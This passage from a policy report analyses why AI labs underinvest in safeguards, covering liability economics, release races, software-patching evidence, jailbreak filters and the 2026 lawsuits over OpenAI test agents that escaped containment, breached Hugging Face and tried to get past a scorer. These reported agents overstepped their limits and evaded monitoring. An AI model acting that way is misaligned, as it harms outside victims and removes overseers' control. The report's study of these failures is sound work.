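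Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a larger shortfall. With the figures in the table above, a firm that bore 8% of the loss would spend nothing on safety. The two calculations make different assumptions about how quickly safety spending reduces risk, and neither uses data from a real safeguard. In both, the firm spends too little, but the size of the shortfall depends mostly on the assumption used.

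The company's value in Ball's example is also out of date. Khomyn, in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, reports that investors expected Anthropic to list at up to $2 trillion. At that price, the fix in the example would be worth up to $2 billion to the company. Market value is not cash, however. Channel 4 News' *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* points out that Anthropic has yet to make a net profit and has committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure. If it failed, its creditors would compete with the victims for its remaining assets.

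Insurance could fill part of the gap, but Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that some disasters would bankrupt the developer and cause more damage than any plausible policy would cover. In the worst cases, there might be no working court left to hear a claim.

Even a very large attack might not reach the cap. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an AI-assisted attack that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that the attackers would have to cut off power to about 100 million people for about a week. The worst grid cyberattack on record caused roughly a ten-thousandth of that disruption. An $800 billion company could in principle pay for the $100 billion of damage, but Ball's example involves fifty times as much.

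Ordinary attacks cause even smaller losses. CSIS's *Who Pays?* lists ransoms of $4.4 million paid by the fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by a law firm in 2026. A ransom is only part of what an attack costs, but a frontier lab could cover losses of this order many times over. It doesn't pay because victims who cannot trace an attack to its model do not claim damages from it. So the judgment-proof problem is a good argument about rare disasters, but it does little to explain why a lab might neglect everyday misuse.

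### Racing to release

The models so far consider one decision at a time and leave out timing. Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that the first company to release a very capable model may win more customers and better access to capital. A lab that moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety therefore risks falling behind. Every lab might prefer a slower, safer pace, but none can trust the others to keep to it.

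Labs choosing between launching at once and delaying to improve their safeguards face a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented numbers, two labs each earn 10 if both delay and 6 if both launch at once, because misuse damages the whole industry's standing. If only one launches at once, it earns 12 and the other earns 4. Whatever its rival does, a lab earns 2 more by launching at once, so both do so and each earns 6 instead of 10.

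A penalty of more than 2 on the lab that launches too early would reverse the result. With a penalty of 3, a lab that launched alone would earn 9 instead of 12, and delaying would be better whatever the other lab did. The penalty could come from a regulator, a court or customers who refuse to buy. It could be smaller than the full harm to the public, as long as it outweighed the advantage of being first.

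Friedman illustrates the dilemma with a remark by Elon Musk, the head of xAI. Musk said he had held back on humanoid robots and AI until he decided that they were coming with or without him, and that it was now "pedal to the metal". He was explaining why he entered the field, and did not say that he had cut back on safeguards. His remark fits the theory, but someone who simply wanted to build robots could have said the same.

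Race arguments often rest on the assumption that all the labs would be better off if they slowed down together. This is plausible when misuse leads to regulation of every lab, but less so when the harm falls on small businesses that will never trace it to an AI model. If outsiders bear nearly all the loss, both labs may earn more by launching immediately than by delaying together, and an agreement between them would not help the victims. The joint slowdown that lab leaders have called for can therefore solve the dilemma only for risks that the labs themselves fear.

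The race argument also conflicts with Tsoy's finding that competition between providers does not change safety investment. The results differ because no one in Tsoy's model gains by being first. Competition should therefore have little effect on safety training that fits into the normal development schedule, but it puts at risk fixes that delay a launch or take computing power from the next model.

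Friedman notes that a lab may also find it hard to profit from a safety tool that rivals can copy once it is released. Khomyn calls AI safety as a whole a public good, and argues that companies' investments in it will earn negative returns unless governments set standards. That claim is too broad, because businesses will pay for agents that are harder to hijack, so that part of safety can earn a return. The claim fits the protection of third parties much better.

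### When users must act too

Opponents of liability for ordinary software often point out that security depends on users as well as vendors. PHP's developers can publish a patch, but somebody has to install it on each server. Suppose an unpatched flaw costs a user an expected $100, and installing the patch costs $10 in lost working time. A user who bears the loss will install it. If the law makes the vendor repay every loss, the user saves $10 by not installing it, and the vendor pays an expected $100 for a flaw it has already fixed.

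If the law puts all the loss on users, the vendor has less reason to write secure code in the first place. A better rule would make the vendor pay for losses that occur before it releases a patch and leave later losses with users who had a fair chance to install it, so that each side pays for the harm it could have prevented.

Even this rule fails when the victims are third parties. An attacker may use an unpatched server to attack other people's systems while doing only $5 of damage to the server's owner. The owner will not spend $10 on the patch, although it would prevent far more than $10 of harm. To work in this case, the rule would also have to make the owner liable to the third parties.

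Frontier labs avoid much of this difficulty because they run their models on their own machines, so every user gets an improved filter at once. The argument that liability makes users careless is therefore weak for cyber misuse of a hosted model. It is stronger for prompt injection, where the customer sets some of the agent's limits. If the lab always repaid a customer's losses, the customer would have less reason to set sensible limits.

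The comparison fails for a different reason with open-weight models. The developer can publish a safer version, but the attacker would have to install it.

### Predictions for the three failures

The models support the expectation that markets will handle prompt injection best, since a lab can charge customers more for an agent that resists hijacking. Tsoy's results suggest that labs will still do too little to prevent hijacking, and that customers will separately make up part of the shortfall at greater total cost. The prediction is weaker where a hijacked agent leaks other people's data, or where customers can't tell a resistant agent from a vulnerable one before they buy.

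The forecast is much worse for cyber misuse, because a lab's paying customers are not the people its safeguards would protect. A lab has an incentive to harden its models only as far as its reputation, the law and the government give it a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's response to the Chinese espionage campaign suggests that this stake is above zero. The formulas also imply that raising a lab's share of the loss from a tenth to a fifth can matter a great deal, because the optimal safeguard budget rises above zero somewhere around that range. Legal rules could therefore change what labs do even if they require far less than full compensation.

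Labs will probably work harder to prevent test agents from escaping in ways that disrupt their own work than in ways that hurt other companies, because no customer pays for better isolation and every halt sets a lab back in the race. OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, though it is a single case. Liability is more likely to work for this failure than for the other two, because victims of an escaped agent are better placed to recover their losses than victims of a criminal. Investigators who trace the agent can identify the lab that ran it, the lab can usually afford to cover the losses, and no customer or outside attacker shares the blame.

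## Evidence from ordinary software: what makes vendors patch faster

Ordinary software companies also have to decide how quickly to fix known weaknesses. Public bodies and security firms have long recorded when vendors learned of flaws and when they released patches, and economists have used these records to work out what makes vendors patch faster.

### Publishing the flaw

Someone who finds a flaw can report it privately to the vendor or publish it, which warns both users and attackers. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from SecurityFocus, a website that listed flaws, and CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. If the chance of a patch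 is the same every day, those figures imply an average wait of about 50 days for a secret flaw and 21 days for a public one.

Vendors also patched flaws sooner when the flaws were severe or when CERT/CC handled them. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better contacts with vendors and supplied useful analysis. It may also have handled the most important flaws.

The study's main weakness is that the published flaws were not chosen at random. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the statistics blog The Shape of Code, shows how much this matters. It reanalyses data that the same team released with a later version of the work. In the raw figures for 2001 to 2003, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones. The post's likely explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those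 first.

The blog then fitted a model to 2,242 records to adjust for severity and other factors, and concluded that patches for privately reported flaws take 35% longer. But that conclusion seems to be backwards, because a positive coefficient in this type of model means a faster patch, and the average effect of private reporting is positive. By my reading of the coefficients, vendors patched private flaws of average severity at 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly. It is still plausible that publicity speeds up patches, but the 29-day figure depends heavily on how researchers account for the differences between public and private flaws.

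Releasing a patch can also prompt attacks, because attackers read the announcements too. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw causes a spike in attacks, which then gradually fades. The PHP patches of October 2026 set off such a spike. But keeping flaws secret is also risky. In the same study, attacks on secret flaws slowly increased until publication and then fell rapidly.

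### Rivals with the same flaw

Different companies often build their products on the same code, so one flaw can affect several vendors. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) uses this overlap to measure two pressures on vendors to patch. When one vendor releases a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers and puts slower vendors' customers at risk. The researchers estimate that this threat speeds up patches by about 24 days. If the vendors also sell similar products, customers can compare their responses and punish the slow ones, which speeds up patches by 52 days on average.

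Vendors with larger sales also patched faster, by about 2.5 days for every 10% increase in sales. This makes sense, since one patch protects more revenue when more people use the product.

The data cover many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003. The journal version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), again finds that vendors respond both to direct rivals and to companies in other markets that share the flaw. But vendors with the same faulty component can often reuse the same repair, so some of the extra speed may come from easier work rather than fear of losing customers.

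Sharing code doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. *Research Paper by Dumitras Presented at IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*, a summary from UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, gives the example of Adobe Reader, which shared flaws with Adobe's Flash Player because it included code for playing Flash files. The researchers found 80 flaws in code shared by two programs. The median gap between the two programs' patches was 11 days, and the longest was 118 days.

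A study of web browsers complicates the case for competition. Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, starts with a model in which browser companies choose how secure to make their products. Some users never switch browsers, and the rest divide among the companies in proportion to the security each offers. Every company then chooses a security level of

s* = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ],

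where n is the number of companies, B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user, and φ sets the cost of security.

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because better security would win it no new users. Each company's security is highest when there are two companies. It is 20% lower with five and 40% lower with ten, because a company gains less from each improvement when it has more rivals. Loyal users also weaken the incentive. If half of all users would never switch, each company's security is 29% lower than if every user might switch.

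Jo (2017) then examined 586 browser flaws that vendors discovered and patched between 2007 and 2016. Vendors patched faster when fewer companies dominated the market, but this effect was smaller for a company in a very dominant position. A more dominant company was slower to patch when the number of competitors was held constant. Jo later published a revised version in an economics journal as *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (2024). The 2017 study is limited because it includes only flaws that were eventually patched. Browser makers may also have changed how they found and fixed flaws over the ten years for reasons unrelated to competition.

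These findings may be compatible. Arora and colleagues counted vendors with the same flaw, while Jo measured how concentrated a single market was. Both findings could hold in a market with three large rivals, as long as customers can tell which vendors are slow to patch and are free to leave. There are only a few frontier labs, so Jo's model would predict that they patch fairly quickly. But a business that has built its product around one lab's API may stay with a slow lab, as a loyal browser user would, at least until switching becomes easy.

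### The share price

*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) examined whether investors punish vendors for flaws. It covered about 150 announcements, mostly from newspapers and CERT/CC, and compared each vendor's share price with the price that the wider market's movement would predict. Vendors lost about 0.6% of their value on average, and more when the flaw was severe or the vendor had no patch ready.

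For a company worth $100 billion, a 0.6% fall is $600 million, enough to pay for many patches. But the study measures the immediate reaction to prominent flaws. Investors may react less now that monthly patches have made such news routine, and a share price can recover within weeks. The result is good evidence that investors cared, but weak evidence of how much a vendor loses in the long run.

It is also unclear how much market value a lab would lose if criminals used its model against a hospital, since investors would value the lab less only if they expected lawsuits, new regulation or embarrassed customers. Researchers could test this once a lab's shares have traded for long enough.

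### Deadlines and bad patches

Security researchers often compromise between secrecy and immediate publication by giving the vendor a deadline. Apiiro's *Patchmageddon* describes the usual convention as publication about 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. It argues that AI has undermined this convention because attackers no longer need as much skill and time to turn a published flaw and its patch into a working attack. Apiiro sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the worry is reasonable. If models shorten that work to hours, the extra 45 days help only users who install the patch at once.

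Vendors can avoid bad publicity by meeting a deadline, but the deadline can also encourage a hasty repair. The Zero Day Initiative, a bug-bounty programme owned by the security company Trend Micro, pays people who report flaws and passes the reports to vendors. Hurley (2022) reports that the programme shortened some deadlines in August 2022 because vendors were releasing incomplete or ineffective patches. One of its staff blamed companies for preferring to assign engineers to the next version of a product.

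This is one programme's account of its own experience, and it doesn't show whether the shorter deadlines worked. It does point to a weakness in all the timing studies above. They count the days until a patch appears, so a vendor that rushes out a bad patch looks better in the data than one that takes another week to fix the flaw properly.

### How a safeguard differs from a patch

This problem is much worse for AI, because a safeguard against jailbreaks only lowers the odds that each attempt will succeed. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with an attack, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the lab improves the filter to stop 99.9%, the chance falls to under 10%. The lab could get almost the same result with the old filter by banning each account after ten attempts, as long as the attacker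 couldn't open new ones. Real attackers also learn from their failures and can reuse a method that works, so these figures probably understate their chances.

No single day therefore counts as the day a lab "patched" its jailbreaks, and it makes little sense to predict that publicity will speed up AI safeguards by 29 days. A researcher could instead measure how long a reported jailbreak keeps working, or how much effort an attacker needs to find another. But if outsiders check only the reported prompt, a lab can block that wording and leave dozens of close variants open, so a deadline for a lab should require a retest with new variants, ideally by someone other than the lab.

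However, labs have a large advantage in delivering their fixes. UMIACS reports on a study of 1,593 flaws in ten popular programs, in which the median share of computers already patched when exploit code appeared was at most about 14%. InfoQ (2021), summarising research on about 18,000 flaws disclosed in 2019, says that defenders took about a month or more to apply available patches. Jo gives the example of WannaCry, which struck in May 2017 even though Microsoft had released a patch in March.

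A lab that hosts its own model has no such delay, which weakens the usual argument for secrecy. Once the lab has changed its service, publishing the weakness exposes few of its own users, but the same jailbreak might work on another lab's model. Outsiders who find such a jailbreak should warn all the affected labs before publishing. None of this applies to open-weight models.

### What should carry over to AI labs

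The software studies apply best to prompt injection, which harms the buyer much as a faulty browser does. If a researcher publishes an attack that works on several labs' agents, customers can see which labs respond, much as software customers could in the studies by Arora and colleagues. I expect both publicity and competition to speed up repairs here. The competitive effect could be smaller than for software, because a customer can look up the date of a patch but needs repeated tests to judge how well an agent resists hijacking.

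Competition is much less likely to help with cyber misuse, and could make it worse. The 52-day effect that Arora and colleagues found came from customers punishing slow vendors. A lab's customers may instead prefer a rival that leaves the weakness open, because the rival's filters refuse less of their work.

Publicity could still put pressure on labs through governments, as the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggest. But officials can only act on the weaknesses they hear about.

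Escaped test agents are an unusual case because the flaws they exploit can be fixed like ordinary software bugs. OpenAI's agents used flaws in an internal package store, which its engineers could fix without waiting for customers to install anything. But outsiders can't inspect a lab's internal network, so no bounty hunter can report the flaw and no disclosure deadline can begin.

Disclosure can help after an escape, as it may have done when Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own agents. A body that received reports of smaller escapes, including ones that harmed nobody outside the lab, could put pressure on labs earlier. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that did not go through CERT/CC, which is a modest reason to think such a body would help. But labs would have to report their own near misses, which software vendors never had to do for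 the flaws that outsiders found.

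## Legal liability: the rules and the lawsuits of 2026

American tort law, which judges have developed mostly case by case, already applies to AI labs. It lets people sue for compensation when someone else's wrongful conduct harms them. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people who have no contract with it. The victim of a cyberattack can therefore sue the lab whose model the attacker used. Winning would be difficult, however, and a lab that expects to defeat such claims has little reason to spend money avoiding them.

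### What a hospital would have to prove

Suppose a criminal gang gets round the filters on a lab's hosted model and uses it to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The hospital spends $3 million rebuilding its systems and loses $9 million in income from cancelled operations. One patient suffers a lasting injury because the ambulance has to drive to another hospital. The gang is abroad and out of reach, so the hospital sues the lab for negligence.

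The lab would probably begin by denying any duty to protect the hospital from criminals, since American law doesn't usually require one party to prevent another's crimes. The hospital would reply that the lab supplied the tool and ran it on its own machines throughout the attack. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts would hear such a case, because courts have recently heard claims against manufacturers that failed to guard their products against misuse. But other courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, partly because they thought liability would be bad for society or hard for courts to manage. The hospital's chances could depend on which state it sues in.

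If the court accepts that the lab had a duty, the hospital has to show that the lab failed to take reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test for this in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. It compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under this test, a lab that skipped a $1 million filter would be negligent if the filter would have prevented $4 million of expected harm, even if strangers would have suffered all of it. A firm in Gordon and Loeb's model would ignore the strangers' losses.

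Courts rarely have figures this neat, so they look at what the company did. They treat breaking a safety statute, or falling short of standards the rest of the industry follows, as strong evidence of negligence. A single successful jailbreak would prove little, because labs admit that no filter stops them all. The hospital would have a stronger case if it could show that the lab had known about this jailbreak for weeks, or had skipped account checks its rivals carried out. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is, which makes negligence harder to prove.

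The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to understand how an AI system works internally to find fault. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from the event itself. This reasoning helps the hospital less, because even a careful lab will have some jailbreaks.

The lab might also argue that the gang's crime relieves it of liability. Under the modern approach, a third party's misuse does this only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Labs have made that harder to argue. Anthropic has published an account of spies using its model, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company's share prospectus warns investors about people using its models for cyberattacks. Still, van der Merwe and colleagues caution that foreseeability is a flexible idea, and judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because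 they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

Factual causation is probably the hardest part. The hospital may never learn that the gang used AI, let alone which model, because the lab holds the usage logs. Even with the logs, the hospital has to show that the attack would probably have failed without the lab's carelessness, which is difficult because the gang might have used an open-weight model instead.

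Courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a lab's liability can change abruptly. Suppose 60% of the attacks that succeeded with the lab's model would also have succeeded with an open-weight model. The lab's carelessness then made the difference in the other 40%, but no single hospital can show that its own attack was probably one of them, so the lab pays nothing. If open-weight models were a little worse and the figure were 40% instead of 60%, every hospital could meet the test. As open-weight models improve, a lab could escape this kind of liability without improving its safeguards.

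The hospital's losses may also be of a kind that negligence law doesn't cover. American courts often refuse compensation for lost income that doesn't follow from personal injury or property damage. California's Supreme Court applied this rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of a gas leak near Los Angeles. If a court treats locked records and disabled servers as damaged property, the hospital can claim the $3 million and the income it lost as a result. Otherwise, it might recover none of the $12 million. Courts clearly recognise the injured patient's loss, but the patient has to prove that the delay caused it.

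A hospital that wins its lawsuit may still recover only part of its losses. If the jury found the hospital 30% at fault for leaving a known flaw unpatched, most states would reduce a $12 million award to $8.4 million. Some states would also make the lab pay only for its own share of the fault, leaving the hospital to pursue the gang for the rest.

The lab's financial incentive depends on all these hurdles together. If the hospital has a one in five chance of tracing the attack to the lab, and then a one in four chance of recovering the full loss, the lab's expected bill for the $12 million loss is $600,000, or 5%. These odds are invented. With the figures used earlier for Gordon and Loeb's formula, a firm that bore 5% of the loss would spend nothing on safeguards. A lab might still spend something to avoid the legal fees and publicity of a long case. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that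 such cases can take years and that most viable claims settle before judgment, so labs have few rulings to show what reasonable care requires.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The hospital might get closer to this standard by suing under product-liability law, which in many states is stricter than ordinary negligence. But courts have more often held that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical object. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. That case concerned harm to a user, so it doesn't settle what a developer owes to strangers.

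Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the law has not settled whether an AI agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. It is also unclear whether courts will treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law largely protects from liability for what their users post. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* adds that customers might sue even over agents they had set up and supervised themselves. These warnings show that Anthropic takes such claims seriously enough to disclose them, but they don't mean it expects to lose, because a prospectus has to list possible problems.

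Courts also impose strict liability for a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, whether care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but judges are reluctant to add new activities. They also seldom apply strict liability to dangerous objects after the owner has sold them.

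That last obstacle matters less for a hosted model, which stays on the lab's machines, and hardly at all for a test with the filters off. Running hacking agents without their usual safeguards is the lab activity that looks most like storing explosives. Few companies do it, outsiders get nothing from it directly, and they cannot protect themselves from a test they don't know about. The lab would answer that it needs such tests to learn how dangerous its models are, and that proper isolation can make the tests safe.

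### What the statutes make costly

Most of the new AI laws penalise a lab for failing to plan or report, and leave compensation to tort law.

| Law | What it makes costly for a lab | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Failing to publish and follow a safety framework, or to report a critical incident: up to $1 million per violation | The state attorney general |
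| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar failures: up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations | The state attorney general |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Failing to report a critical incident | State authorities |
| California's SB 813, as drafted in 2025 | Nothing directly; a certificate from an approved private body would strengthen the lab's defence in court | Labs that victims sue under tort law |
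| California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025 | Nothing directly; AI auditors would have to register and meet standards of independence | State authorities |
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Losing the defence that the AI acted by itself | Anyone with a claim under another law |
| EU AI Act | Breaking the rules for general-purpose models: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
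| EU Product Liability Directive, from December 2026 | Injury, damage to private property or loss of private data because of a defective product | Injured people, but not businesses |

A lab with $40 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion under the EU AI Act, 1,200 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover a breach by an unreleased model.

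The American reporting laws could miss most of the incidents relevant to this report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain that the California, New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. Ordinary misuse counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A lab that discovered the attack on the hospital would not have to report it under these laws.

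The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted in July that the Hugging Face breach met all these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR's investigators later found that the agents had tried to get past a supposed scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. But it is still hard to show that a breach with limited damage made a catastrophe materially more likely.

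Reporting is meant to get the facts to the government early, but a lab usually has to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the conditions for reporting apply. Arnold and Llerena would have labs report any incident that reveals an unexpected capability or a security failure, even if nobody was hurt. They would also give agencies the power to ask follow-up questions, since current reports need little more than a date and a short summary. A wider duty would help victims of escaped agents, who might otherwise never learn whose agents harmed them.

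Of the American statutes, AB 316 is the most useful to someone who already has a claim. It prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The statute therefore does little for the hospital, because the lab would blame the gang and not the model.

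The EU's directive is more generous to individuals. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. The company's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

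Businesses can't claim under the directive, so a European hospital could not use it to recover its $12 million. The injured patient could claim, but would first have to persuade a court that the model was defective. A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts have yet to decide what a bystander may expect of a chatbot that criminals have jailbroken. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for businesses, as well as individuals, to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

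### The suits over the labs' own agents

In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a lab whose researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought the lab could plausibly be liable. The Hugging Face breach was similar but smaller, and it lacks most of the difficulties that the hospital faces.

Hugging Face, however, indicated that it would not sue. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided it was important that "somebody do it", according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). By then the chip maker Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face. The law can make labs liable for harm caused by their escaped agents and still put little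 pressure on them if the companies harmed would rather not sue.

LASST claims that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly entering a computer system without permission or causing someone else to do so. Only the owner or lessee of the computers can sue for damages under that law, and LASST was not hacked as far as it knows. It therefore relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful business practices that have cost them money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST has a fair chance of being allowed to sue.

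The word "knowingly" may be a greater obstacle for LASST. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but LASST still has to show what people at the company knew. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness." The alerts in the weeks before the breach support the claim of willful blindness, as does OpenAI's decision to restart the tests after its agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI can answer that the people who restarted the tests didn't understand what the agents were doing, which sounds more like carelessness than knowledge.

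LASST asks the court to prohibit unauthorised access and unfair practices, but does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." An order simply to obey the law would add little, though OpenAI could then be held in contempt of court for any later breach. It would be more useful to require particular precautions, such as cutting test networks off from the internet, but a judge would need technical help to write such an order.

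On 12 November four other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law. Whitmer is one of their lawyers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists incidents such as a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university library. The plaintiffs argue that the companies have no realistic plan to control their models, and they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that the plaintiffs want to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control.

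The incidents are useful evidence of poor containment, but the remedy sought is much broader than they support. A judge who accepted all these facts could still order better isolation and monitoring and let development continue. Judges may also feel that legislators should decide whether to stop a whole industry.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the most substantial of the three cases on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, a condition that interferes with the rights of a whole community. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. It also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with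 public material and redacted messages.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* rightly warns against reading the number as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that escaped its limits but did no harm would presumably count too.

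The state also alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. That conflicts with OpenAI's July statement, which credited its own security team. A court will probably have to settle the order of events, because the state wants to use it as proof that OpenAI's monitoring was poor.

The state wants court orders, restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint asks for civil penalties and equitable relief, though NPR describes the money as damages, so a successful case would not compensate victims as an ordinary tort claim would. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If every customer who read a misleading safety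 promise counted as a separate violation, the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

A nuisance order could also be expensive. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld an order that made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes, and they settled two years later for $305 million. That ruling depended on the companies having promoted paint they knew was harmful, and California makes a similar argument about what OpenAI knew. But while contractors can remove lead paint, ending this nuisance would require OpenAI to change how it runs tests, and a judge would have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

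The deception claim may be easier to prove, because the state can compare OpenAI's promises about monitoring with its records. But a lab that promised less would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone. SB 53 partly prevents this problem by requiring large labs to publish a safety framework. The title page of the state's complaint cites the two older laws and not SB 53, even though California wrote SB 53 specifically for frontier developers.

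OpenAI says California has singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesman points to OpenAI's published reports, stronger safeguards and new method for identifying agents that act against instructions. A problem being common would not excuse breaking the law, but it could help OpenAI argue in its defence that it took as much care as its peers. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the state's allegations.

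An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs. The FTC has for years used its power over unfair practices against companies with poor data security, and could try to use it against labs with poor safeguards. According to Free Press Journal, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that responsibility lies with the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody expected.

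None of these three suits would decide whether a lab must pay when an outsider uses its model for a cyberattack. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on developers of general-purpose models. The closest cases now concern violence. Reuters counts more than 30 suits against OpenAI over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). Florida's suit includes claims of negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and refers to another shooting (ABA Journal, *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*).

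A ruling that OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of a violent user would help the hospital establish duty, at least as an example to courts elsewhere. It would help much less with causation and loss, because the shooting cases are simpler on both points. The plaintiffs in those cases know who the attacker was and which service he used, and death and injury are plainly losses a court can compensate.

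### The argument over stronger liability

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, but they see good reasons to have both. A regulator has to write rules before it knows what will go wrong, whereas a court can judge a lab's conduct afterwards. Companies may also find it harder to win over courts in many states than a single agency. And a lab has a reason to exceed the official standard if it can be liable even after meeting it.

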